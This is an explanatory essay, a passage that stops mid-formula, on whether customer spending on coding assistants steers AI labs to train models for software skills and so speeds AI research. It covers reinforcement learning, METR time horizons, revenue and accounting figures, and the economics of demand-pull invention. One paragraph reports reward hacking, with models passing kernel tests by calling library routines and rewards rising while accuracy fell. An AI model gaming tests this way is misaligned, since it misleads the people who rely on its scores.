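# How revenue from coding assistants shapes the training of AI models

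## The argument and the ideas it needs

Coding assistants are products that help people write software using a language model, a program that predicts and produces text. Well-known examples include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train their own leading models. A lab may sell a coding assistant itself or sell access to its model to another company that builds one. Either way, the lab receives some of the customers' money and has to decide what to train its next model to do.

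One argument connects this spending to the pace of AI research itself. It has four links:

1. Customers pay for help with writing software, and pay more for better help.
2. AI labs respond by putting more training into software skills.
3. The models get better at software as a result.
4. The same skills serve AI research, much of which consists of writing and running programs, so the research goes faster.

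If all four hold, people who buy help with ordinary software, such as a shop's website or a bank's payment system, end up speeding the development of AI. A separate and perhaps harder question is whether the labs would have trained on code anyway.

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has made a similar argument. In a podcast quoted in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives' *Frontier AI's Economic Engine*, he gave two reasons for the company's focus on coding. Models that code well help the company do its own AI research faster, and coding is the nearest large market, whose returns keep the research going. In the four-link argument, customer demand leads labs to train models for coding, and the benefit to research follows. Douglas put research first, as a motive in its own right, and the market second, as a way to pay for it.

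### How labs train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the lab feeds the model very large amounts of text and code, split into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and labs measure a model's input and output in tokens. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough of this, the model has learned what code tends to look like, including bad code, and can continue a half-written program or letter.

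Labs then train the model further in several ways. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook drawn from the author's own training runs, distinguishes imitation of worked examples, tuning towards a learned model of human preferences, and reinforcement learning in which a program does the judging. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A score that a program can compute is called a checkable reward. For code, the program usually runs the tests that come with the task and gives a score of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

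*DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, gives the goal of this kind of training as a formula. The procedure looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the task, *y* is the model's attempt and *r* is the reward, either 0 or 1. The second term measures how far the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, has drifted from a reference copy, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The objective is to pass as many tests as possible while keeping the model close to the reference copy.

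Suppose, for example, that the model makes eight attempts at one bug and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below it. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, uses these differences (in its full form it also rescales them) to make the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If all eight attempts fail, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the bug.

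This is why reinforcement learning cannot build coding skill from scratch. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) ties its success to whether the pretrained model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour. Verma had a broadly similar problem with a fairly small model, of 14 billion parameters, on bugs that involve a whole code base. After repeated repairs, the training ran stably but the model still was not learning, so Verma had it learn from a stronger model instead.

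Code suits this training unusually well. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that work with checkable rewards often centres on mathematics and coding because a program can check whether an answer is right. For open-ended tasks, researchers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model applies, and the training then depends heavily on how good that judge is. A lab therefore has a technical reason to train on code, apart from any commercial one.

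### From finishing a line to finishing a task

Early coding assistants mostly completed lines of code. The tool gave the model the text around the programmer's cursor, and the model predicted the next tokens, which is almost the same task it learned in pretraining. The programmer then accepted the suggestion or kept typing.

A coding agent is given a goal, such as finding out why a login page fails and fixing it. It plans, edits files, and runs the program and its tests without needing a person at each step. The model itself only produces tokens. Software around it, called a scaffold, turns some of those tokens into commands, runs them, and feeds the results back to the model, including any error messages. Agents are more convenient than tools that only complete lines, and they also matter for training, because a test can score a whole repair but a single suggested line seldom has its own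 test. They are also closer to what researchers need, since a tool that only completes lines is of limited help in running an experiment.

Agents also use far more tokens, since they read files, retry and go back over their earlier steps. Labs sell some of this use through flat monthly plans and some by the token. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calls the flat plans a fantastic deal for heavy users of coding agents, but reports that business customers now pay by the token and that some have been startled by their bills. When customers pay by the token, labs earn more from longer agent tasks.

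The usual public measure of such sales is run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, most often one month's, scaled up to a year. A tool that took in $1 million in June has a run rate of $12 million, even if it had no customers in January and loses half its June customers in July. Formulas vary, and Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews reported that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12 and adds the two (quoted in Willison, 2026). When a business is growing fast, its run rate can be well above its actual revenue in any twelve months so far.

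The most widely cited measure of skill is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR has a set of more than a hundred tasks, and it pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times, fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. An agent built on GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, that agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

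A model's time horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% chance of success, and the estimate is not precise (METR, 2026). People often misread it as the time an AI can work alone, but agents usually finish much faster than the people given the same tasks. Those people came to each task without background, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours and someone who knows the project perhaps much less. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A rising time horizon is therefore good evidence of skill at well-specified technical work, including some of the work AI researchers do, and weaker evidence of skill at vaguer work.

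### Funding and steering

Coding revenue can affect a lab in two ways. It can increase the lab's whole budget, whatever the lab spends it on (the funding effect), or it can raise the share of the training budget that goes to software skills (the steering effect).

Two imaginary labs each spend 100 units on training, 30 of them on code. Coding customers double the first lab's revenue, and it doubles its training budget while keeping each kind of training's share the same. The second lab's revenue stays flat, but its managers see that coding customers are the ones worth winning, so they move 20 units from other training to code.

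| | All training | Code | Everything else | Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either lab at the start | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Revenue doubles, shares fixed | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Revenue flat, a fifth moved to code | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Only the lab with flat revenue has been steered, even though the lab that doubled its revenue now does more training on code, 60 units against 50. Anyone who looked only at the amount of coding training would pick the wrong lab, because a growing industry will do more of almost every kind of training whether or not anybody is steering it. To detect steering, we need the share of training devoted to code, which labs rarely publish. Even that share doesn't show why the training changed, because the bottom row of the table would be the same if the managers had moved the 20 units to automate their own research.

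Both effects can speed up AI research. The richer lab can afford more researchers, more chips and larger experiments, as it could with any product that sold as well, such as a translation service. The steered lab has no more money, but its researchers get a better programming tool. The gain from funding is smaller than one would expect from the revenue alone, because serving customers also takes chips. As MBI Deep Dives points out, chip time used for internal research can't be used to serve paying customers.

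### What would break each link

The claim that customers pay for coding help would fail if most of the money came from other uses, or if spending on coding fell sharply once companies had seen a few months of bills at per-token prices. It could also fail less visibly if customers spent heavily but were content with last year's model at a discount, because that revenue would give labs little reason to improve. Buyers switching to the model that codes better, or paying extra for it, would be evidence against this second possibility.

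How labs respond to that money is harder to establish, because a rival explanation predicts much the same behaviour. The essay *AI hasn’t seen widespread adoption* argues that labs pour resources into programming to automate their own work, and cites as support that most benchmarks use Python or web languages. That evidence fits both explanations. Python is the everyday language of AI research, but customers want web pages, and few AI researchers need a model that is superb at making them. The rival explanation has better support elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as making "closing the loop", the use of AI to improve AI, the core of a business plan in which failure means losing to rivals. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* attributes two motives to the leading labs, revenue from businesses and a fast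 route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the board. The claim that customers shape training would fail if labs with few coding customers trained just as heavily on code, or if the shift towards code came well before there was any prospect of revenue. Heavy training on software that customers need and researchers don't would support it.

More training might also raise scores without producing better software. Unit tests, which are small checks on individual pieces of code, often miss unusual cases, and a model can learn to pass the test without doing the task, a failure known as reward hacking. *TritonRL* (2025) describes this failure in the writing of kernels, the low-level programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. Models told to write a kernel called a ready-made library routine instead and passed. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed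 for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to errors in the reward, but a rising score on automatic tests still doesn't establish that a model has the skill. Performance on real work is a better guide. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole rather than by automatic checks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI and Google are many times shorter than benchmark trends imply. Some of that gap may come from the comparison itself, since Naam's benchmark figures are estimates derived from a general index of capability. Still, if the gap kept widening, it would seriously weaken the case that more training produces better software.

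The step from software to research could fail even with excellent coding agents, because research also takes judgment about what is worth trying. METR added open-ended tasks to its suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that one task was to design new evaluations of AI and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is similarly difficult to train for, because success is ill-defined and takes a long time to become clear. This gives serious reason to doubt how far coding skill carries over to research, though a model with poor judgment could still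 save a researcher weeks of programming.

The other obstacle is a shortage of chips. In the loop that Davidson (2026) describes in *Updates from METR report*, better models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which in turn yields better models. But labour can increase without adding much to effort if every idea has to wait for computing power to test it. Davidson thinks that recent progress rules out the strongest form of this worry, but that a shortage could still slow research later. The sign would be a lab whose agents write ever more code while its models improve no faster than before. In that case the funding effect, which pays for chips, would do more for research than the steering effect.

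## How coding tools became a leading source of AI revenue

A good deal of public evidence supports the first of the four links, that customers pay well for help writing software. Much of it comes from companies that were raising money when they published it, or from their investors.

### From a $10 subscription to billions

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, previewed Copilot in 2021 and began charging individuals $10 a month for it in 2022. It ran on OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on code (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub was when Microsoft bought it in 2018. A year later Microsoft said 20 million people had used Copilot, and in January 2026 it reported 4.7 million paying subscribers. At the original $10 a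 month, those subscribers would bring in $564 million a year, though business plans cost more.

Revenue grew faster at Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model. Its maker, Anysphere, reported run-rate revenue of $500 million in June 2025 and $1 billion that November. This rose to about $2 billion in February 2026 and, according to press reports, above $4 billion in June. Cursor has relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of what its customers pay has gone to those labs. SpaceX has since bought Anysphere.

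Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in May. By November its annualized revenue was about $1 billion. In February 2026 Anthropic put the figure at over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year (quoted in Willison 2026). The number of weekly users doubled in the same six weeks, so most of the growth came from new users rather than higher revenue per user. Many of the new users were probably at companies, since business subscriptions quadrupled over the same period (Constellation Research, *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*).

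The present Codex had a slower start. OpenAI launched it in May 2025 as an agent that worked on a separate computer in the cloud. Developers had to spend hours recreating their software and settings there, and couldn't correct the agent halfway through a task. 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the journalist Dan Shipper's interviews with the Codex team, describes how OpenAI then rebuilt the agent to run on developers' own machines. By October 2025, use of Codex's extensions for code editors had grown more than tenfold.

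The public figures for Codex are mostly user counts, and they are hard to compare. Codex had over 5 million weekly users in June 2026, 20 million active users in August (according to 钛媒体's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？*), and over 40 million weekly users in October. But the October count also includes ChatGPT for Work, and in July OpenAI had turned the Codex desktop app into the new ChatGPT desktop app, so some of the apparent growth may come from people who already used ChatGPT for other things.

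Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, more recently estimated the combined total for Claude Code and Codex at $24.0 billion, up from about $1 billion a year earlier (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*).

| Product | Newest figure | Date | Kind of measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 4.7 million | January 2026 | Paying subscribers | Microsoft |
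| Cursor | Above $4 billion | June 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Press reports |
| Claude Code | Over $2.5 billion | February 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Anthropic, in Willison |
| Codex | Over 40 million | October 2026 | Weekly users, with ChatGPT for Work | 机器之心 |
| Claude Code and Codex | $24.0 billion | September 2026 | Investor's estimate of business spending, annualised | Rojas |

This table shouldn't be used to rank the products, because Cursor's figure is four months newer than Claude Code's and revenue in this market changes quickly. When Anthropic announced the $2.5 billion figure for Claude Code, its run rate for all products was $14 billion, so Claude Code made up about 18% of the total. By the end of October, the total had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If Claude Code had kept its share,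 its run rate would have been about $14 billion by then.

### Coding's share of business spending

Menlo's estimates are the most detailed attempt to compare coding with other uses. They put business spending on AI applications at $77.3 billion, of which coding takes $34.0 billion and chatbots and general office assistants $25.0 billion. The growth rates that Menlo gives make it possible to work out the year before:

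| | 2025 | Share of applications | 2026 | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | about $4.4 billion | 23% | $34.0 billion | 44% |
| Chatbots and office assistants | about $8.3 billion | 44% | $25.0 billion | 32% |
| All applications | $19.0 billion | | $77.3 billion | |

On these figures coding went from about half the size of the chatbot market to well above it within a year.

The $34 billion in Rojas's headline overstates what companies spent on coding tools during 2026. 岳 (2026) explains in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that Menlo's figures are annualised, with the latest taken in September. Because the market grew nearly eightfold in a year, customers would have paid much less over the year as a whole.

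There are other reasons to treat Menlo's estimates with caution. Its survey reached almost 400 decision-makers at American companies, who together oversee a little more than $4 billion of AI spending. From their answers and its own market analysis, Menlo estimated $176.8 billion for all business use of AI, over 40 times what its respondents control. In the coding estimate, Claude Code and Codex account for $24.0 billion and independent companies such as Cursor for $10.1 billion. Together they make up the whole $34 billion, which leaves no room for Copilot, one of the best-known coding products, unless Menlo counts it among the independents or under office software.

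Menlo also gains if investors believe that business demand for AI is large and that Anthropic is winning it. Its estimates come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), which appeared under a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock-market listing, signed "From your partners at Menlo Ventures". The firm discloses its stake, and its estimates can still be right, but they are worth checking against other numbers. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $122.7 billion a year with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's was $40 billion in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The total is $105 billion, which includes OpenAI's individual subscribers, whom a measure of business spending should leave out. Google's sales and growth up to September could explain the difference,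 but Menlo's figure looks high.

### Whether buyers pay for the better model

Rojas argues that companies rarely switch coding assistants because they build their reviews, tests and internal tools around one model and would rather extend a contract than retrain a team. If this were the only factor, labs could rely on revenue from their existing customers for some time.

Menlo's figures on direct sales of model access suggest that buyers switch suppliers. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share of business spending on such access rose from 40% to 55%, OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell by more than half, from 21% to 9%. These shares cover every kind of use, so they can't show that coding skill caused the change.

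Models with freely downloadable weights cost American businesses an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models. 岳 reports that the downloadable models' share of the tokens businesses used rose from 11% to 19% over the year to September, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. Some customers who need only adequate work have chosen the cheaper models, but most of the money still goes to models that cost about five times as much per token. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, interprets this as the strongest models winning nearly all the spending. Menlo has a financial interest in that conclusion because it has invested in the maker of one of those models, though the prices are consistent with it.

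### Anthropic's accounts

The best evidence on total revenue comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Revenue in the filing means money earned under accounting rules. It rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion, fourteen times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Revenue has grown more slowly since then, reaching $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

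Claude Code can't account for all of Anthropic's revenue growth. Revenue grew more than ninefold from 2023 to 2024, before Claude Code existed, and about twelvefold in the year it appeared. Anthropic was already selling its models to other companies, some of which used them in their own coding products. Claude Code may have helped Anthropic keep growing that fast from a much larger base.

Anthropic's accounts also don't separate coding from other work. 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese article on the filing, reports that Anthropic divides revenue by how customers pay: $13.06 billion by usage and $3.22 billion in subscriptions in the first half of 2026. Claude Code brings in both kinds of revenue, so neither figure shows how much it earns in total.

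According to the filing, people on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code cost their employers an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of the plan's Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or as much as $1,500 a month. This compares an average with an extreme, and the heaviest users of almost any product spend far more than typical ones. Even so, few people would probably spend $1,500 a month using a chatbot for everyday tasks such as editing emails.

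Large organisations account for much of the growth. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers bringing in more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier, excluding individual subscribers, now spend roughly nine times as much. Anthropic says this expansion often starts with programmers, who try Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it, helped by colleagues' trust in their judgment of technical tools. A programmer's $20 subscription can therefore lead to much larger sales that also cover work other than coding.

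The funding effect depends on how much money remains after the lab has paid to serve its customers. At the start of 2025, Anthropic was spending $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, it was spending 48 cents, and it made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, the only one in the quarterly results it disclosed. It still had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026.

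By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors, while its revenue since 2023 came to about $21.3 billion. Coding customers have therefore probably added more to its budget so far by persuading investors that the business will grow than by paying for the tools.

### What run rates hide

Anthropic's quarterly accounts provide a check on the run rates it announced earlier. In late May 2026, the company put its run rate at over $47 billion, according to Willison. Its revenue for the whole second quarter was $11.56 billion, or $46.2 billion annualized, so the announced figure was about right for a month in the middle of that quarter.

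Actual revenue from July 2025 to June 2026 was about $19.7 billion, or roughly 42% of the $47 billion run rate. Comparing one company's run rate with another's annual sales is therefore a very misleading way to judge their relative sizes.

An unusual month can inflate a run rate too. Willison repeats an anonymous AI consultant's story, told to Axios, about a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. Multiplied by twelve, that spending would add $6 billion to a run rate, more than Anthropic earned in all of 2025, even though the client presumably set limits the next month.

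### Gross and net sales

Part of the revenue gap between the leading labs comes from accounting methods. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic uses gross reporting, recording the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net reporting for certain partner sales, recording only its own share. If the provider keeps $20, gross reporting shows $100 of revenue and net reporting shows $80, although the lab has $80 to spend in either case. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the sale to the customer. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic has kept the gross method in its filing.

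OpenAI has used this difference to dispute Anthropic's revenue figures. In April 2026, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in a memo that Anthropic's run rate, then about $30 billion, was overstated by about $8 billion, Gizmodo reported. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances later told Axios that net reporting would lower the company's revenue by only 6–10%.

The filing helps decide between them. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If removing the cloud companies' cut lowers total revenue by 6–10%, those companies keep about 13–21% of the sales they handle, an ordinary commission. For Dresser's $8 billion to be right, they would have to keep more than half. The anonymous source may well have an interest too, but the smaller correction is much easier to believe.

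Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, argued in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's run rate would survive an audit by a large accounting firm. Anthropic has since published accounts and OpenAI has not gone public, so more doubt remains about OpenAI's figure.

### Counting the same dollar twice

A different problem arises when somebody adds up the revenue of several companies. Suppose a customer pays an editor company $100, and the company passes $70 of it to the lab whose model it uses:

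| | Receives | Passes on | Keeps | Reports as revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor company | $100 | $70 | $30 | $100 |
| AI lab | $70 | $0 | $70 | $70 |
| Total | | | $100 | $170 |

If a customer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays $70 of that to Anthropic, both companies can honestly report their revenue, but the total is $170 when the customer spent only $100. Adding Cursor's run rate to Anthropic's counts every dollar that Cursor pays Anthropic twice.

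Counting resold services twice can greatly inflate estimates of AI revenue. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) finds that company filings and executives' statements supported a total of $63.2 billion in business AI revenue as of May 2026. To avoid double counting, Dubach subtracted $11 billion for sales that involve both Microsoft and OpenAI, and an assumed $7 billion for Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google. Without these deductions, the total would have been 28% higher.

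Double counting inflates industry totals, but the same arrangement can make one lab's coding income look too small. Menlo's $24.0 billion covers what customers pay for Claude Code and Codex and excludes what Cursor and its rivals pay the labs for models. If those independent companies passed on 70% of their $10.1 billion, as in the example, up to $7 billion more of programmers' spending would reach companies that train models. The true share is probably lower for firms that run cheap downloadable models or train their own.

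### Why a small group of users spends so much

The extra tokens that agents use add up quickly. Take a short question to a chatbot, with 500 tokens going in and 500 coming out. Then take an agent that fixes a bug in 40 steps, reading 30,000 tokens of code and earlier results at each step and writing 500. Dubach gives the April 2026 prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices:

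| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat question | 500 | 500 | $0.009 |
| Agent's bug fix | 1,200,000 | 20,000 | $3.30 |

The bug fix costs nearly 380 times as much as the question. In practice the gap is smaller, because labs charge less for text that the model has just read. But even with a 90% discount on everything the agent read, the bug fix would still cost about 70 times as much. A monthly budget of $1,500 covers about 450 such tasks at $3.30 each, or some 20 every working day. One person can complete that many by leaving several agents running at once.

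The other half of the explanation is the value of the work. Suppose an engineer costs an employer $10,000 a month. Even the $1,500 a month that the heaviest users spend pays for itself if the agent saves more than 15% of the engineer's time, about six hours in a 40-hour week. Engineers who finish early also have other work to do, and the employer can compare the bill with the cost of hiring someone else. Few other uses of a chatbot allow such an obvious comparison. Agents may not save that much time, though, and a company could keep paying for a year or two before it found out.

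### How use divides

Coding's share of AI use varies widely across studies of different products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, found that 4.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were about programming. Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts samples of Claude use by task, put coding at 36% of conversations in Claude's chat product in September 2025. *State of AI* (2025), by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, found that programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year.

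Some of the difference comes from who the users are. ChatGPT has a mass audience that wants recipes and help with letters, Claude appeals more to programmers, and OpenRouter's customers are often developers building their own products. None of the three is a fair sample of all AI users. The ChatGPT study also ended before Codex became popular and left out customers who pay by the token.

Whether we count requests or spending matters at least as much. If a lab's models receive 96 chat questions and 4 bug fixes of the sort described above, coding is 4% of the requests. The chat questions cost $0.84 in total and the bug fixes $13.20, so coding is 94% of the spending. With the 90% discount on text the agent reads, it is still 74%. A lab could therefore earn most of its money from coding even if coding made up a small share of its messages. This example does not describe ChatGPT's actual revenue,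 because most of the programming messages in OpenAI's study were presumably ordinary questions about code, which cost no more than other questions.

Token counts are a better guide to revenue than message counts, but they include much more than coding. Agents accounted for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter by September 2026, and their use had grown 37-fold since February, according to 岳's description of Menlo's report. That total includes agents that check invoices or answer customers' complaints, which also read and reread long documents. Because downloadable and closed models differ in price, a customer can also double its token use while cutting its bill by switching to a cheaper model.

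## How market size can steer invention

Coding customers now spend enough to matter to any AI lab, but that alone doesn't show that labs train their models differently because of them. Since the 1950s, economists have studied whether demand affects what people invent, first with patents and later with medicines. Their estimates give a rough idea of how strongly a growing market attracts research.

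### Patents and sales

The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in the 1960s that demand largely determines what people invent. He assumed that the ability to invent is widespread and that inventors work on what they expect to be profitable. A larger market should then attract more invention, partly because a good idea earns more there and more people work in it and notice problems worth solving.

*Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) describes how Schmookler tested whether market size steers invention. Schmookler counted US patents on capital goods, the machines and equipment an industry uses in production, and assigned each patent to the industry that would use the invention. A new loom counted towards textiles even if a machinery company had invented it. He then compared each industry's patents with its spending on new equipment. In samples of up to 23 industries between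 1936 and 1950, differences in spending accounted for 85–92% of the differences in patents.

Economists usually express the relationship between market size and invention as an elasticity, the percentage change in inventions that goes with a 1% change in market size. Schmookler found an elasticity close to 1, so an industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many patents.

Schmookler's sample was small and leaned towards old industries such as clothing, timber and paper. Scherer repeated the test on 245 manufacturing industries, using ten months of patents from 443 large American corporations. Four students with technical training read the patents to work out which industries would use each invention. Investment still predicted equipment patents, but the elasticity fell to 0.69, so doubling investment went with about 60% more patents. For inventions in industrial materials,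 the elasticity was between 0.44 and 0.59.

Scherer also tested a rival explanation, that invention happens where science makes it easy. An industry's sales explained only 24% of the variation in how many patents its own firms produced. When Scherer let the effect of sales differ between seven groups of technologies, such as organic chemicals and electronics, the figure rose to 81%. Electronics firms produced far more patents per dollar of sales than sugar refiners. Code may have a similar advantage over other skills a lab could train models in, since a program can check the answers.

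### What counts as demand

By the 1970s, several studies of individual products had concluded that demand drove most innovation. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reviews the best known of these studies. In one, Myers and Marquis interviewed firms about successful innovations. They attributed 45% mainly to market factors, 30% to manufacturing needs and 21% to a technical opportunity, and they counted the first two groups, three-quarters of the total, as responses to demand. However, most people would not describe a manufacturer's need for a smoother production line as market demand.

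Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, objected that this literature used "demand" so broadly that it explained very little. According to Chidamber and Kon, Mowery and Rosenberg accused the studies of confusing market demand with human wants, which have no limit. People have always wanted to live longer, so that want can't explain why a particular drug appeared in 1985 and not in 1935. Every successful product also meets some want, so anyone who counts wants as demand will find demand behind every success. Mowery and Rosenberg would say that demand had pulled an innovation only if the demand curve had demonstrably shifted, meaning that buyers would now purchase more than before at the same price. They accepted that an innovation needs demand to succeed, but denied that demand is enough to produce one.

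Casey traced the history of high-fructose corn syrup through forty years of records and found that it came out of medical research on how cells use energy. The looser definition would obscure this origin, because the syrup gave American food companies a cheaper substitute for sugar and made a great deal of money, so it looks like an obvious answer to a market need.

Schmookler's patent counts are less vulnerable to this objection because he measured demand in dollars. But invention can also increase demand, since an industry may invest more when a good new machine becomes available. To separate cause from effect, researchers need a change in the market that inventors didn't cause.

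### Prices and market size

Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change explains why firms would choose one line of research over another. Acemoglu's (2016) lecture slides, *Directed Technological Change*, use the example of technologies for skilled and for unskilled workers. Firms develop whichever kind is more profitable. A technology may be more profitable because the goods made with it sell at a higher price (the price effect) or because more people can use it (the market-size effect).

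These effects often conflict. When skilled workers are scarce, the high price of what they make encourages inventors to create tools for them, but there are few workers to buy those tools. According to *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002), the balance depends on how easily producers can substitute one kind of worker for the other. If substitution is easy, scarcity does little to raise prices, and market size matters more. The market-size effect can even be so strong that having more skilled workers eventually raises the relative demand for them, because inventors respond with so many tools that make them more productive.

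Air conditioners are an example of prices steering research. *Market Size in Innovation*, by Acemoglu and Linn, cites a study of air conditioners sold at Sears, an American department store. From 1960 to 1980, the typical air conditioner became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, its cost changed little but its efficiency improved a great deal, which the study attributes to higher energy prices.

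Acemoglu and Linn define market size, loosely, as the number of users multiplied by what they are willing to pay. By this measure, a small group of lawyers who pay a lot for each document and a large group of students who pay very little could be equally attractive markets for an AI lab.

The theory predicts where research will go, but research might do more good elsewhere. Acemoglu argues in *Distorted Innovation* that markets can systematically misdirect innovation when it has costs or benefits for people other than the buyer and seller. If coding assistants speed up AI research, that would be an effect of this kind, because a bank that uses one to repair its payment system has no reason to take it into account.

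### Evidence from medicines

Drug companies face the same problem of cause and effect as Schmookler's industries, because a good drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn got around it by using the ageing of the American population. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey from 1996–1998 to work out how much of its income each age group spends on each category. They then calculated a potential market for every five-year period from 1970 to 2000:

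$$M_{ct} = \sum_a u_{ca}\, i_{at}$$

Here *u*<sub>ca</sub> is the share of income that age group *a* spends on drug category *c*, and *i*<sub>at</sub> is the group's total income in period *t*. Because the spending shares stay fixed, the potential market changes only when an age group's size or average income changes, not when a successful new drug wins more customers.

As the baby boomers moved into middle age, approvals of drugs for the middle-aged rose and approvals of drugs for the young fell. A 1% increase in the size of the potential market led to roughly 4% more new non-generic drugs. The result held when Acemoglu and Linn accounted for scientific advances, including those in biotechnology.

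The elasticity of 4 measures the response to changes in the potential market. A 1% increase in the potential market was associated with a rise of roughly 4% in actual spending, so the elasticity with respect to actual spending is about 1. This conversion is rough, and some of the extra spending may have been on the new drugs themselves.

The timing of new drugs supports the idea that companies plan for demand. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval. Drugs with entirely new ingredients responded most to the size of the market at approval and five years later. This suggests that companies were acting on forecasts 10 to 20 years ahead, though ageing is unusually easy to forecast.

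Acemoglu and Linn's own model also shows how demand and scientific opportunity work together. The rate at which new drugs appear in line *j* is

$$n_j = \max\{\delta_j \pi_j - r,\ 0\}$$

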